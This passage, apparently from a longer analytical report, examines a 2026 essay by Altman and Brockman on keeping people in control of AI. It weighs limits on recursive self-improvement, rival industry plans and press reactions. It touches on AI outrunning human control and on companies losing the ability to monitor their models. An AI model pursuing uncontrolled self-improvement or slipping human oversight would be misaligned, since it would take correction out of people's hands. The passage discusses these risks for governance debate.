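The essay proposes nothing like the merger in the Demis plan. Laboratories would share standards and measurements but otherwise go on competing, and OpenAI has already begun to publish its perplexity scores. The essay praises competition for providing choice and protecting against concentrated power, which is hard to reconcile with a merger that would remove both. It doesn't reject a merger outright, but it gives no indication that Altman had recently presented one to his employees as an option.

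Their sentence on competition and concentrated power is also the closest the essay comes to a public rejection of the Eliezer plan. The two wishes that 龙 attributed to Altman in October, for human control of AI and against too much concentrated power, both appear in the essay's first few paragraphs, which is some evidence for that retelling. However, the October headlines were about a company that defeats its rivals, while the essay is mostly about people losing control to an AI, whoever owns it.

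A limit on recursive self-improvement would block the first step of the Eliezer plan, but a company could still take that step by ignoring the limit while others respected it. Altman and Brockman do not explain how the other companies should respond. Without an enforcer, the careful companies would give the lead to the least careful one by complying.

The essay doesn't settle the choice that Altman reportedly said OpenAI must make within about a year. It leans towards common rules, but these could be enforced by an international agency, national regulators, or the Standards Authority that OpenAI was planning with Google and Anthropic. OpenAI could commit itself to any of the three in 2027 without contradicting the essay.

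### How the press and the critics received it

The Next Web published Constantin's article on the day the essay appeared. Its headline, about limits on how much smarter than people AI can get, accurately summarizes the first principle, and its second line gives the authors' statement that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. Constantin noted in the opening summary, where hurried readers would see it, that the first limit was missing. Faisal, writing for the Pakistani site Paktechstan, was similarly careful and gave the lack of enforcement its own subheading.

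Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, treated the story as a joke about a man worried by something he is doing himself. "If only there was someone who could do something about it," he wrote for Futurism. Landymore has a point, but the headline misrepresents the proposal. Altman and Brockman were mainly concerned with how far AI gets ahead of people, and in a passage Landymore quotes, they call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. He also reports that OpenAI had paused training in September, so the company had done something about the pace, at least for a while.

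Neither Faisal nor Landymore connected the essay with the October talk. Constantin traced the essay to Altman's UN speech and to a July appeal by 1,134 employees of OpenAI and other laboratories, apparently without mentioning the talk either. Journalists with a signed text did not need an anonymous account from six weeks earlier, and they had a more recent comparison to make. Still, the omission is a little surprising, since an outlet could have presented the essay as a first sign of which path OpenAI would choose.

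Hours before the essay came out, Anthropic's chief executive had published his own, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It set out principles for legislation, including outside testing, evaluators with the same access as employees and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Faisal contrasts these principles with OpenAI's silence about government. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which Landymore at first describes as a delay to the model's release. Even Mowshowitz (2026), a specialist, left OpenAI to the ninth of ten sections in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, under the heading "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace".

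The bluntest reply came from Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning. In a one-paragraph commentary that shares the essay's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the two principles "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little unfair, because a company that could no longer monitor its model would fail to meet the first principle and have to stop. But the criticism holds if the company decides for itself whether it has met the principles, because a limit that rises whenever the developer feels confident enough would restrain nobody in a race. Altman and Brockman have not yet said who else would decide.
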